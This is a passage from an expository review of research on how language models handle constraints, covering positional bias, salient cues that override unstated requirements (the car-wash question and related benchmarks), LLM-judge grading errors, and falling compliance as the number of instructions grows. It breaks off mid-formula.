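Suppose a prompt has three tokens, and each one spreads its attention evenly over itself and the tokens before it. After one layer, the first position holds only the first token, the second holds an equal mix of the first two, and the third holds an equal mix of all three. In the second layer, the last position averages these three positions, so the first token's share is (1 + 1/2 + 1/3)/3, or 61%. The second token's share is 28% and the third's is 11%. Earlier tokens have larger shares because they reach the last position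 by more paths.

Real models also have residual connections, so each layer adds the result of attention to what was already at a position instead of replacing it. This gives the last token a direct route to the output. If each layer keeps half of the old content and takes half from attention, the shares after two layers become 32% for the first token, 24% for the middle one and 44% for the last. The middle token now has the least influence, although the calculation ignores what the tokens mean.

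### The dispute over the cause

Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, works out this calculation for any number of tokens and layers. Let M be the matrix for even attention, in which row i has the value 1/i in its first i places and 0 elsewhere. Let I be the identity matrix and α the share that each layer takes from attention. After H layers, the influence of each token on the last one is given by the bottom row of

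[(1 − α)I + αM]ᴴ

The three-token example is the case where α = 1/2 and H = 2. It is fair to assume that an untrained model spreads attention evenly, because its random weights don't systematically favor any token. Chowdhury therefore argues that the U shape is present before training starts.

Chowdhury tested this by giving Qwen2-0.5B, a 24-layer model, random weights and measuring how strongly a small change to each of 2,048 input tokens would affect the final token's internal state. The result closely matched the predicted curve and was the same with and without rotary position embedding (RoPE), a common way of marking each token's position. The fully trained model still had a U-shaped curve, but a deeper one, with the highest influence about 1,000 times the lowest, compared with about 100 times before training.

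Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, give a similar account for trained models. Causal masking shifts influence towards the start of the prompt, while residual connections and any position encoding that favours nearby tokens shift it towards the end. They estimated how much each layer takes from attention, rather than assuming a constant mix. Across 30 combinations of model and dataset, the average distance between predicted and measured influence was 0.09, where 0 is a perfect match. The distance was 0.62 for an earlier theory that ignored residual connections.

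Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025), in a paper also titled *Lost in the Middle*, look for the cause in what training requires a model to retrieve. They trained small models from scratch on lists of 64 items. One task was to recall the whole list in any order, and another was to recall only the last one to seven items. Models trained on the first task started their recall from the beginning of the list, and models trained on the second did better the closer an item was to the end. Two GPT-2 models trained on both tasks together recalled items near the start and end of the list more accurately than those in the middle. Llama-3.2 1B, trained the same way, remained almost perfectly accurate, although it now began its recall from both ends of the list.

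The whole-list task gave every item equal importance, so the training data can't explain why models began at the start. Salvatore and colleagues attribute this tendency mostly to processing text in one direction. They trained T5, an encoder-decoder model, on the same task. Its encoder lets each input token attend to later tokens as well as earlier ones, and the model was about equally likely to start anywhere in the list. A recurrent network, an older type that reads text in order, strongly favoured the beginning.

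Both sides connect the advantage of early text with one-directional processing, but they disagree mainly about the advantage of recent text. If Chowdhury is right, a model with causal masking and residual connections should favour the last token from the start, whatever its training data, and ordinary training should not remove that tendency. If Salvatore and colleagues are right, the tendency should grow or shrink with how often the training data requires recent information.

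Existing results don't settle whether position bias comes from a model's architecture or its training. Rahimi, Nouri and Yaghoobzadeh (2026), in *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling*, measured how much each position contributed to the next word in four models, and the pattern barely changed when they scrambled the words. That suggests a stable bias in the models, but all four were already trained, so it could have come from either source. Liu and colleagues found that the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 favoured only text near the end of the prompt, while the 13- and 70-billion versions favoured both the beginning and the end. All three have causal masking and residual connections, so those features alone can't explain how accuracy varies with position.

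Chowdhury also doesn't claim that influence is the same as retrieval accuracy. The near-perfect recall of the whole list suggests that a token with little influence might still have enough to be retrieved. But 64 items is a very short prompt, so this result doesn't show that equal demands in training would remove the dip at 64,000 tokens.

A sharper test would be to train T5 to recall only the last few items, since Salvatore and colleagues trained it only on the whole list. Their theory predicts that it would come to favour recent items, whereas the architectural theory gives no reason to expect this from an encoder without causal masking. A second test would train a standard chat-style model on data that most often requires information from the middle, and track both influence and accuracy as it learns. Chowdhury lists training of this kind as future work. If accuracy in the middle caught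 up while the influence curve stayed U-shaped, the architectural theory could be right about influence and Salvatore and colleagues' theory about accuracy.

A third explanation concerns RoPE, which encodes position by rotating parts of each token's internal representation at different speeds. Over long distances the fast parts complete many turns and stop giving a consistent signal of distance. In *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs*, Zhang, Ping and colleagues (2026) calculate that in a typical set-up about 53 of 64 parts are still consistent at 100 tokens but only about 30 at 32,000. Their method changes the position numbers but not the order of the text, so that relevant sentences count as closer to the question. On a test whose questions share few words with the evidence, this raised Qwen2.5-7B's score from 28.5% to 46.1%, though gains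 on ordinary question answering were at most a few points.

This doesn't contradict Chowdhury's finding that RoPE makes no difference before training, because a model can learn to depend on RoPE later. But fading with distance could explain only why models use recent text well. The first sentence of a prompt is the furthest from a question at the end, yet in the 2023 experiment GPT-3.5-Turbo did best when the answer was at the start. The method also blurs the order of irrelevant text, so the improvement may not come from shorter distances alone.

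### Position in realistic retrieval

Many assistants use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which searches a collection of documents and adds the best matches to the prompt. *Do RAG Systems Suffer From Positional Bias?* (Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues, 2025) found that position matters little in these systems. The first experiment was a controlled test like the one from 2023, with one relevant passage among four harmless ones. Qwen 2.5 7B scored between 79.0% and 82.7% depending on where the relevant passage was, and no model tested varied by more than about five points.

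They then used the top five passages from a real search and tried several orders, including one that put the highest-ranked passages in the positions that each model handled best. With that order, Qwen scored 71.7%, compared with 71.0% for a random order, and Llama 3.3 70B scored 74.3%, compared with 74.6%. None of the orders differed significantly from random shuffling.

Cuconasu and colleagues attribute this to the other passages the search returns. For more than 60% of questions, the top ten results from the stronger search methods included at least one passage that lacked the right answer but was highly likely to make the model give an answer anyway. These misleading passages tend to rank near the top, so an order that favours the relevant passage favours them too. In the controlled test, a single misleading passage lowered Qwen's score by about six points, more than the worst position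 did.

These results are good evidence against spending much effort on reordering search results, but weaker evidence that a constraint can safely go anywhere in the prompt. The prompts contained only five passages, the questions were factual, and several passages could contain the same answer, whereas the allergy may appear in only one email. Averages can also stay equal when a new order corrects some answers and spoils others.

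### Finding a constraint and acting on it

A wrong answer doesn't show whether the model failed to find the relevant text or found it but didn't act on it. Liu and colleagues have some evidence that failing to find the text isn't the whole problem. When they replaced the related passages with random ones, the right passage was often easy to pick out by the words it shared with the question. Accuracy rose but still depended on position. In the maths experiment, by contrast, models gave many answers to neighbouring problems, which suggests that they had selected the wrong part of the prompt.

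Coding agents make it possible to study the effect of position more closely because they have to apply the same rule repeatedly. In *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, McMillan (2026) added one rule to the instruction file that Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, reads at the start of each session. The rule was to begin every new or modified function with the comment "// @tracked", which the agent never wrote without being told to. McMillan placed the rule at five positions in a 250-line file, from line 2 to line 250, and ran 50 sessions with Claude Sonnet 4.6 at each position.

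Position had no detectable effect. The experiment was large enough that it would very probably have detected a ten-point difference, but a smaller one remains possible, and a Bayesian analysis gave no positive evidence that position has no effect. Evidence on the order of constraints within a list is also mixed. Purpura and colleagues found that some models favoured early items and others late ones, while *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale* (2025) reports no consistent pattern.

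The amount of code the agent had already written did matter. With each additional function in a session, the odds that the agent included the comment fell by about 5.6% on average, though not steadily. In sessions with an omission, the first one typically came at the fourth function. An agent that adds the comment to three functions and leaves it off the next has evidently found the rule, so the omission looks like a failure to act on it. McMillan noticed this pattern during the analysis and had not set out to test it, and its shape varied between coding tasks.

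Position could still matter, because each new function puts more text between the rule and the code the agent writes next. One could test this by stopping a session at the first omission and asking the agent what the rule is. If it couldn't answer, a reminder close to the next function should help. If it answered correctly and still left the comment out, position would be an unlikely cause, and a program that checks each function would be safer than another reminder.

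## How a prominent detail outweighs an unstated constraint

In the experiments on position, the prompt always contains the relevant fact or rule. A hidden constraint is not stated in the prompt, and it often competes with a salient cue, a prominent detail that suggests a different answer. In the car-wash question, the cue is the short distance. Opper's *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* (2026) put that question to each model once, and 42 of the 53 answered "walk".

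A count like this can't show whether the models ignored the car or considered it but gave the distance more weight. In *The Model Says Walk*, Li and colleagues separated these possibilities by independently varying the distance and whether the constraint applied.

### How distance and the constraint combine

They ran seven open-weight models, whose internal values anyone can download and inspect. Five came from Alibaba's Qwen family, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, and two from OpenAI (GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B). The models did not write out an answer. Li and colleagues added "Final:" after each question and read off the probabilities of "WALK" and "DRIVE" as the next word. The decision score is the difference between their logarithms:

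s = log p(WALK) − log p(DRIVE)

A positive score means walking is more likely than driving, and a negative score means the reverse. At 0 the two are equally likely, and at 2.3 walking is ten times as likely as driving.

Six of the seven models favoured walking to a car wash 100 metres away in all six phrasings of the question. They did almost as badly when the user wanted to fill the tank at a nearby petrol station or replace a flat tyre at a nearby tyre shop. Across the three situations, those six models favoured driving in only 9 of 108 prompts, while GPT-OSS-120B favoured it in 16 of 18. The tyre question is debatable because driving on a flat tyre can damage the wheel, and the same paper elsewhere gives a flat tyre as a reason not to drive.

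Li and colleagues then tried 14 distances from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. They did the same for a trip to a coffee shop, where walking makes sense if the shop is near. If a model treated the car's presence as a requirement, the car-wash score would stay below zero at every distance, and they expected it to form a flat line. Instead, the car-wash curve had much the same shape as the coffee curve, only lower:

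s_wash(d) ≈ s_coffee(d) + δ

Here d is the distance and δ is a roughly constant negative number. The two curves had a correlation of 0.80 to 0.97 depending on the model, and the average δ ranged from −2.0 to −10.1.

For coffee 10 metres away, Qwen3.5-27B's score was 6.1, which makes walking about 450 times as likely as driving. For a car wash 10 metres away, it was 2.4, or about 11 times as likely. The need to have the car at the car wash greatly reduced the preference for walking but did not reverse it. The model switched to driving at 1 kilometre for the car wash and at 3 kilometres for coffee. The constraint therefore acted like extra distance, adding a reason to drive without ruling out walking.

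GPT-OSS-120B gave the right answer even though the constraint shifted its preference less (δ = −2.5) than it did for four models that failed. GPT-OSS-120B barely favoured walking even for coffee 10 metres away (0.9), so a small shift was enough to make it favour driving.

Li and colleagues conclude that the constraint influences the decision but does not determine it. A flat line across distances is a strict standard, though. Someone who knows that the car has to be there could still be surer of driving 10 kilometres than 10 metres, because the distance adds a second reason to drive, so a slope is not a fault in itself. The stronger evidence is that six models had scores above zero at short distances, meaning they favoured walking when the requirement should have ruled it out. GPT-OSS-120B did not, but it was right only 31.7% of the time when it wrote full answers to a wider range of requests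 in which something had to be at the destination.

Models sometimes follow the constraint despite a prominent cue. In one variation, a cheaper shop could not provide the service the user needed, and five of six models chose the right shop at every price. In another, the user had to get a heavy purchase home, and four of six gave the right answer at every distance. The curves with and without the constraint were still similar, but the constraint shifted them enough to outweigh the cue.

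### Which unstated requirements models miss

Li and colleagues wrote the Heuristic Override Benchmark (HOB), a set of 500 prompts, to see how widely this happens. In 142 of the prompts, a cue such as nearness, speed or a low price conflicts with an unstated constraint, and most of the rest are variants of these. Fourteen models each answered every prompt ten times. Qwen3-32B graded the answers, and two people who regraded 300 of them agreed with its grades 89.7% of the time on average.

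The models were right in 84.2% of responses to the 142 prompts, but much less often when something had to be at the destination.

| Hidden constraint | Example | Average of 14 models | GPT-5.4 | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presence | The car has to be at the car wash | 61.5% | 60.6% | 31.7% |
| Capability | A person on foot can't carry a sofa | 91.0% | 99.4% | 70.0% |
| Validity | A car with a flat tyre isn't fit to drive | 93.3% | 93.1% | 84.1% |
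| Scope | A petrol station may not repair tyres | 83.9% | 81.1% | 73.9% |
| Procedure | The shop is closed | 81.7% | 74.2% | 78.8% |

Presence constraints were the hardest kind for 12 of the 14 models. Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the two exceptions, scored 91.1% on them. But the benchmark pairs presence constraints only with cues about nearness or speed, and nearness was also the hardest kind of cue, so part of the difficulty could come from the cue rather than the constraint type.

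A more controlled comparison varied only the strength of the cue, for example by placing the car wash 50 metres from the front door, a ten-minute walk away or two miles away. Across 19 situations with three such versions, average accuracy rose from 70.0% with the strongest cue to 76.1% with the middle one and 84.3% with the weakest. This fits the distance experiments, since a weaker cue is easier for the constraint to outweigh.

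The benchmark also includes 141 prompts rewritten to remove the constraint, such as a trip to the car wash to buy a gift card. Eleven of the 14 models did worse on these, which suggests that some of their correct answers came from a habit of choosing the more cautious option. But the rewrites often changed more than the constraint. In the car-wash case, a road trip became a friend's birthday. On average, the two versions of a prompt also differed in length by about ten words. Any of these changes might have affected the answer.

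### Scoring both versions of a request

Li and colleagues therefore built CORE-100, a set of 100 situations in which a very small edit removes the constraint. One edit replaces a couch, which is too heavy to carry, with a lamp. They kept a situation only if at least four of five human raters agreed on the best action in each version and the edit reversed that action. Two more people had to confirm that nothing else had changed. Of 141 candidates, 100 passed. In July 2026, ten models answered each version seven times by choosing between two labelled options, and a program read the choice.

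Let pA be the probability that a model chooses the action the constraint requires, such as driving, when the constraint applies. Let pR be the probability that it chooses the same action when the edit has removed the constraint. Selectivity, S, is the difference:

S = pA − pR

A model that always drives has pA = pR = 1, and one that always walks has pA = pR = 0, so both have a selectivity of 0. A model has a selectivity of 1 only if it always drives when the constraint applies and never drives otherwise.

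The same two numbers give a balanced accuracy. A model is right with probability pA when the constraint applies and 1 − pR when it doesn't, and the average of these is:

Balanced accuracy = (pA + 1 − pR)/2 = (1 + S)/2

An ordinary test contains only requests where the constraint applies, so it reports pA. Subtracting the balanced accuracy shows how far the ordinary test overstates a model's performance:

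pA − (1 + pA − pR)/2 = [pR − (1 − pA)]/2

In the last expression, pR is how often the model over-applies the constraint and 1 − pA is how often it misses the constraint. Ordinary accuracy is therefore too high by half the difference between these rates. It would be too low if a model missed constraints more often than it over-applied them.

GPT-5.4 had a pA of 0.92 and a pR of 0.31, which gives a selectivity of 0.92 − 0.31 = 0.61 and a balanced accuracy of 1.61/2 = 0.805. It missed 8% of constraints and over-applied 31%, and its balanced accuracy is lower than its pA by half the difference between those rates, or 0.115 (0.111 with unrounded figures). The human raters had a pA of 0.965 and a pR of 0.098, for a selectivity of 0.867 and a balanced accuracy of 0.933. GPT-5.4 was thus about 5 points behind them on pA, the ordinary measure, but 13 points behind on balanced accuracy.

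| | pA | pR | Selectivity | Balanced accuracy | pA on presence constraints |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.876 | 0.938 | 0.96 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.96 | 0.12 | 0.843 | 0.921 | 0.85 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.99 | 0.17 | 0.826 | 0.913 | 1.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.816 | 0.908 | 1.00 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.610 | 0.805 | 0.47 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.410 | 0.705 | 0.28 |
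| Human raters | 0.965 | 0.098 | 0.867 | 0.933 | – |

All ten models over-applied constraints more often than they missed them, so ordinary accuracy overstated every model's performance by 4 to 11 points. Claude Opus 4.6 ranked first on ordinary accuracy but fourth on balanced accuracy, because in 19 of the 100 situations it usually chose the constrained action in both versions. Only DeepSeek V4 Pro had higher selectivity than the raters, but the raters' answers were used to decide which situations to keep, which somewhat inflates their score.

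Selectivity weights both errors equally, though one is often worse than the other. Someone who drives to the car wash to buy a gift card wastes a little fuel, while someone who walks there to have the car washed has to go home for the car. A user who mainly wants to avoid missed constraints might reasonably prefer Claude Opus 4.6, which missed none.

Presence constraints were again the ones that models missed, although this breakdown covers only 16 situations and was not planned. When a user asked whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tyres fitted, the average model said "drive" 46% of the time. The four strongest models on presence constraints scored 96% or more. The viral question may have helped them if it or similar questions were in their training data.

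Another version of each CORE-100 prompt included a clause stating the constraint. With this clause, Llama 4 Scout chose the constrained action 16 percentage points more often than with an irrelevant clause, and GPT-OSS-120B chose it 12 points more often. Irrelevant clauses had little effect, so the improvement came from what the clause said. The models that gained most had missed the constraint most often, which suggests that they can often act on it once they no longer have to infer it.

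The results depend on the exact model and its settings. *The Carwash Test, Part II* (chorrocks, May 2026) put the car-wash question to consumer chat apps, once for each model and setting. With thinking switched off, four GPT models, from 5.2 to 5.5, wrongly advised walking. Their answers were identical word for word, so the four failures may not be independent. With thinking on, all but GPT-5.4 passed. Claude Opus 4.7 also passed. How the newest models of late 2026 would do on CORE-100 is unknown.

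### A judge that expects the constraint

Paired scoring can also go wrong if the grader expects the constraint in both versions. Li and colleagues had GPT-5.4 grade 480 CORE-100 responses after a program had identified the choice made in each. When GPT-5.4 was given only the question, the correct answer and the response, its results matched the program's on all 480.

The grader received one description for all versions of a situation, and that description stated the constraint, for example that a drive-through requires a vehicle. It still graded every response correctly where the constraint applied. But it marked 95 of the 96 correct responses to the edited versions as wrong. The grader had the correct answer to the edited version with or without this description, so describing the constraint was enough to override that answer.

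This matters for studies that use an LLM judge to measure over-application. A judge with such a description would count a response as over-applying constraints when the model had correctly ignored them. The risk is smaller in HOB, which told the judge when the constraint had been removed, but human graders still agreed with the judge less often on the prompts without the constraint.

### Impossible tasks surrounded by numbers

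*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) studies longer requests in which the prominent details are mostly numbers. Its benchmark, SaliTrap, contains 1,145 tasks that can't work as described. In one, a worker has to carry 300 kilograms of sand by hand in an open funnel. The user gives the funnel's dimensions, the distance, the walking speed and the price per trip, then asks for the number of trips, the cost and a schedule. At 8 kilograms per load, the calculation gives 38 trips and 304 yuan, but the sand would run out of the funnel.

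Other tasks involve using a compass in a strong magnetic field, studying now to improve last week's exam result, or paying at a supermarket with amusement-park tokens. A response succeeds if it identifies the problem and doesn't give a plan or result that assumes the task is possible.

Claude Opus 4.7 did this in 54.8% of cases, GPT-5.5 in 45.5%, Claude Opus 4.6 in 44.5% and GPT-5.4 in 41.2%. The other eight models were below 30%, with MiniMax-M2.7 lowest at 8.8%. In 28.6% to 60.0% of cases, depending on the model, the response worked through the task without raising an objection.

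These rates do not estimate how often models fail in everyday use, because Wu and colleagues kept only tasks that had produced a failure. They generated the tasks automatically and tested them on a pool of four strong models. If a model spotted the problem too easily, another model rewrote the task to hide it better. The pool included Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, so the selection directly disadvantaged some of the models that the benchmark later compared.

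Success rates fell in all four task categories as the number of irrelevant numbers in the task increased. But this correlation compares different tasks, and those with more numbers may also be longer or harder in other ways. The HOB comparison of strong and weak cues is better evidence that the cue itself matters, because it kept the situation fixed. A similar test here would add irrelevant numbers to the same sand task one at a time.

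Some models recognised the problem but complied anyway. GLM-5.1 did so in 44.0% of tasks and Kimi-K2 in 42.4%, more often than either succeeded (27.1% and 23.9%). Claude Opus 4.7 did so in 13.5%. Wu and colleagues also report that GLM-5.1 complied in 86.2% of the cases where it recognised the problem, but that figure excludes cases where it recognised the problem and declined. Including them lowers the share to about 62%.

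A response that explains that the funnel won't hold sand and then works out the trips for a bucket of the same capacity might help the user more than one that stops at the objection. However, the scoring instructions count an early objection followed by a long calculation as a failure. A response that mentions the problem in passing and then schedules the workers with their funnels deserves that score, but the published rates don't separate these two kinds of response.

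Wu and colleagues then took the cases in which four models had noticed the problem but complied, and asked about the impossible premise without the surrounding task. The models answered correctly in 90.1% to 96.5% of these cases. Wu and colleagues conclude that the task suppresses knowledge the model has. The result supports this only for the cases they tested, where the model had already shown that it noticed the problem. It doesn't show whether the knowledge was present in the larger group of responses that contained no objection.

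In Jo's February 2026 car-wash study, with no special instructions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 recommended walking in all 20 trials. When Jo asked how the car would get washed if the user was walking, the model corrected itself 95% of the time. Jo acknowledges that the follow-up question is leading, but the hint would have been harder to use without knowledge of why the car had to be there.

### Whether an instruction can fix the problem

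If models have the knowledge but don't use it, telling them to check for hidden requirements should help. Wu and colleagues tested an instruction to check whether the tools, materials and conditions met the task's basic requirements, and to say so if they didn't. It raised GLM-5.1's success rate from 25.9% to 57.4% and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's from 13.4% to 42.5%. A stricter version, which required the model to judge feasibility in a separate first step, raised them by only 18 to 19 points.

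Li and colleagues found much less benefit on CORE-100. They tried three instructions on each of four models: think step by step, list the conditions the goal requires, and break the goal into steps or resources. Only one of the 12 comparisons showed a gain that remained statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. Breaking down the goal raised DeepSeek R1's selectivity by 0.04, from a baseline of 0.84. Half of the 12 estimates were negative.

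Telling GPT-5.4 to list the necessary conditions barely helped it with hidden constraints. Without the instruction, it missed 8.4% of constraints, nearly all of them presence constraints. The instruction lowered that rate by 0.4 percentage points, while over-application rose by 4.9 points.

The same instruction had appeared to help on HOB. With it, GPT-5.4 answered 74.8% of all 500 prompts correctly ten times out of ten, up from 65.8%, and Llama 4 Scout answered 57.8%, up from 51.2%. But Llama's score on prompts with a hidden constraint fell from 66.9% to 57.0%. Its overall score rose only because it improved greatly on the rewrites that had no hidden constraint. GPT-5.4 improved on both kinds of prompt, so mixing them can't explain its gain. Li and colleagues say that the two benchmarks differ in too many ways to identify the cause.

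SaliTrap and CORE-100 measure different things, which helps explain why their prompting results seem to disagree. Every SaliTrap task is impossible, so its success rate corresponds to pA, and it has no equivalent of pR. An instruction that made a model question every request would raise the score just as well as one that helped it recognise impossible tasks. SaliTrap also left much more room for improvement. The two models in Wu and colleagues' prompting experiment started below 26%, while the four in the CORE-100 experiment already respected 87% to 100% of the constraints that applied.

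The SaliTrap result is good evidence that an instruction can make models object to more impossible tasks, but it leaves open whether they would also object to possible ones. Wu and colleagues could test this by replacing the funnel with a bucket and repeating the experiment with and without the instruction. The gain would be real if the model still planned the bucket trips when given the instruction, but if it started objecting to the bucket, much of the gain would come from greater caution.

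An earlier test suggests that such caution can be severe, but its numbers are hard to trust. In *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) tested ten models in May 2026 with the same three instructions, plus one that asked the model to imagine an important resource missing. Accuracy improved by 1 to 4 points on average when the constraint applied and fell by more than 40 points when it didn't. Asking Claude Opus 4.6 to list the necessary conditions lowered its accuracy by 35 points on the versions without a constraint, but the same instruction slightly raised its accuracy on them in the July experiment.

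The May study used an earlier version of the 100 situations and a single LLM judge, Qwen3-32B, while the July study used a program to read the choices. If the judge scored answers as though the constraint applied in both versions, it could have produced a false loss of this size, though neither paper tests whether this happened. The July figures are more reliable because they don't depend on a judge. In that study, telling DeepSeek R1 to imagine a resource missing made it over-apply constraints 31 points more often. Its accuracy when the constraint applied barely changed, so a test of only those cases would have missed the problem.

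### The same prompt, alone and inside a longer one

An instruction that works can stop working when a developer puts it into a real product. Jo's two car-wash studies used a framework called STAR, in which the model writes down the situation, task, action and result. In the first study, Jo ran 20 trials of each prompt on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Without special instructions, the model never recommended driving, and giving it the role of an expert adviser made no difference. When Jo added STAR to the role, the model recommended driving in 85% of trials.

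Giving the model more facts helped less than STAR did. When Jo replaced STAR with a description of the user that mentioned a Honda Civic parked in the driveway, the model recommended driving in only 30% of trials. It had the car's location but still tended to treat the question as one about distance. With STAR, success seemed to depend on how the model described the task. It wrote about getting the car to the car wash in all 17 successful trials, and described the task in terms of the person in the three failures.

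STAR is a standard framework for preparing interview answers. InterviewMate, which coaches people during job interviews, included it in its prompt. When the product began to answer "walk", *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (Jo, 2026) tested the framework inside that prompt. The prompt had more than 60 lines, with rules about style, length and the use of exact numbers. On Claude Sonnet 4.6, the original ten-line prompt scored 100% in 100 trials. The same framework inside the longer prompt scored 0% with one user profile and 30% with another, in 20 trials each.

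Jo attributes the failure to instructions such as "Lead with specifics", which may encourage the model to state its conclusion first. Any reasoning that follows can then only defend or contradict that conclusion. In one response from a separate manual test, the model began with "Short answer: Walk", went through the STAR steps, noted that the car had to be there and ended by recommending driving.

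That response shows that order can matter, but it doesn't explain the trial results. In the condition that scored 0%, Jo's scoring program found no mention of the constraint in any of the 20 responses, so the model apparently didn't reach the right conclusion too late and may not have reached it at all. The longer prompt also told the model to act as a job candidate and to use 30 to 60 words for most answers, and either instruction could have left less room for reasoning. Removing one instruction at a time would show which was responsible.

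Both studies use a single question and have no version without the constraint, so a prompt that scored 100% might also make the model recommend driving to buy a gift card. The results show that the longer prompt removed an improvement, but not whether that improvement had made the model better at recognizing when the car is needed.

The answer format may also have affected the CORE-100 results. The choice goes on the first line of the response, so a model that doesn't reason beforehand would commit to an option before it could list any conditions. This can't be the whole explanation, because DeepSeek R1 and GPT-OSS-120B reason before they respond, and the instructions helped them little or not at all. But the format could have hidden a benefit of the instructions for the other two models. Li and colleagues could check by moving the choice to the last line and rerunning both versions of each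 situation.

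## What happens when a request carries many constraints

The interview prompt in Jo's second car-wash study had more than 60 lines of rules, and some products give a model hundreds. The host's menu request can also grow into a long list if he or she adds a budget, a tone and a layout, until the nut allergy is one requirement among a dozen. Models usually meet most of the requirements, but the chance that they meet all of them falls quickly as the list grows.

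### Hundreds of keywords in one report

*How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* (Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models in July 2025 with a benchmark called IFScale. Each model had to write a business report that included a list of exact words, such as "accountability". The lists had 10 to 500 words from companies' annual filings, and a program searched each report for them. With 500 words to include, the best model included 68% of them.

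Accuracy declined in three ways. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, both reasoning models, were almost perfect up to 150 words or more and then fell steeply. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet lost accuracy steadily. Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 4 Scout dropped sharply on fairly short lists and levelled off between 7% and 15%.

The order of the list mattered most at moderate lengths. On short lists, models missed words in the first and last thirds about equally often. The bias towards earlier words peaked at 150 to 200 words and shrank above 300, where models missed words throughout the list. Putting the most important requirement first may therefore help with a moderately long list but does less for a very long one.

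The kind of error also changed as the lists grew longer. On short lists, many models omitted words about as often as they altered them, for example by writing "accountable" for "accountability". On long lists, most errors were omissions. With 500 words to include, Llama 4 Scout left out about 35 for every one it altered. Most models' reports still stayed coherent, according to ratings by o4-mini, so a reader without the list would have seen little sign that anything was missing.

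This test is too easy for newer models. Arize, a company that sells monitoring tools for AI applications, reran it in May 2026 and published the results in *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions* (2026). Three of the original models scored within about 10 points of their old results. The newer models included all 500 words, so Arize built a vocabulary of 10,000 words and kept lengthening the lists.

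DeepSeek V4 Pro began to miss required words at about 750 and missed nearly half at 2,000. Claude Opus 4.7 included only about half at 5,000. GPT-5.5 stayed at 99% up to 5,000, apart from one dip, and Gemini 3.1 Pro also did very well up to that point. Above 5,000, Gemini often used its whole output allowance on reasoning and wrote little or no report. GPT-5.5 sometimes stopped partway with a note that the request was impractical, so the user could at least see that something was missing.

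Arize plans a formal paper and warns that the results apply to named items, not every kind of instruction. That limit matters because a required keyword needs only one mention, whereas "no nuts" has to hold for every dish. Kutomanov (2026) points out in *Instruction Capacity* that IFScale rejects reports that only list the words, so the score also depends partly on how hard it is to fit them all into one sensible text.

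### When one missed rule is enough

IFScale reports the share of individual constraints a model satisfies. When a report must include 5,000 specified words, GPT-5.5 scores 99%, so a typical report still omits about 50 of them. As constraints are added, the share of reports that satisfy all of them drops much sooner.

Suppose a model satisfies each of ten constraints 90% of the time, independently of the others. It would satisfy all ten in only 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, of responses. To satisfy all ten in 90% of responses, it would have to satisfy each one about 99% of the time.

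*When Instructions Multiply* (Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues, 2025) tested models on ManyIFEval, which adds between one and ten compatible rules to the same 216 writing tasks. According to Kutomanov's summary of the results, GPT-4o followed a rule 94% of the time when it was the only one, and followed each rule 85% of the time on average when there were ten. It followed all ten in 21% of responses, close to the 20% expected if it followed or broke each rule independently (0.85¹⁰).

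If GPT-4o had still followed each rule 94% of the time, it would have followed all ten about 54% of the time. The further drop to about 20% comes from GPT-4o following each rule less reliably when the others are present. Using an LLM judge would have hidden much of this decline. At ten rules, a GPT-4o judge accepted 65.7% of responses as fully compliant, while Harada and colleagues' checking program accepted 21.3%.

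Newer models show the same steep fall at higher numbers of rules. In July 2026, *Prompt Design at Scale* (Eliav) asked five models to write a short essay that followed between 10 and 160 rules. Five rules were always present, including a word-count range, a number of paragraphs and an exact closing sentence. The others required or banned particular words. The table gives the share of essays that followed every rule.

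| Number of rules | 10 | 20 | 40 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.8% | 75.0% | 23.8% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 91.9% | 82.5% | 31.2% | 1.9% |

The other three models also reached zero or nearly zero by 80 rules. This happened whether the rules appeared as a bulleted list, plain text, prose or a table, and whether they were in the developer's standing instructions or the user's message.

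The combined effect of many small risks can't fully explain this result. Eliav found the same collapse when counting only the five fixed rules, and five small risks do not add up to almost certain failure. Those rules must have become much harder to follow as the others accumulated, possibly because dozens of required words are hard to fit into an essay of fixed length.

Kutomanov's general objection to such tests is that extra rules may overload the model, but they also make the task harder because they all constrain the same text. In a coding test by Harada and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept every line within 79 characters 97% of the time when that was the only rule, but 2% of the time when five other rules also applied. Those rules included requirements for a licence notice and documentation for each function, which both add lines that can exceed the limit.

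To separate the effect of having many rules from the effect of conflicts between them, Kutomanov gave GPT-4o mini a meaningless text and a list of rules that each replaced one word with another. These rules cannot conflict, yet accuracy still fell as their number grew. The model could handle about 37 rules and still make 95% of the replacements correctly. So conflicts between rules are not the only limit, at least in this small and fairly old model.

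### From one constraint to twelve

*Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, 2026) studied shorter lists of constraints in more detail. Its benchmark, Constraint Saturation Evaluation, combines 1 to 12 constraints drawn from 36 types. A typical prompt asks for a short essay on renewable energy with exactly three paragraphs, no word longer than eight letters, three required words and one forbidden letter. A program rejects combinations that no text could satisfy, and other programs check the responses. Vasileva published results for 15 models in August 2026.

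The per-constraint rate fell along a smooth curve:

Per-constraint rate = 72.0% × 0.922ᵏ⁻¹

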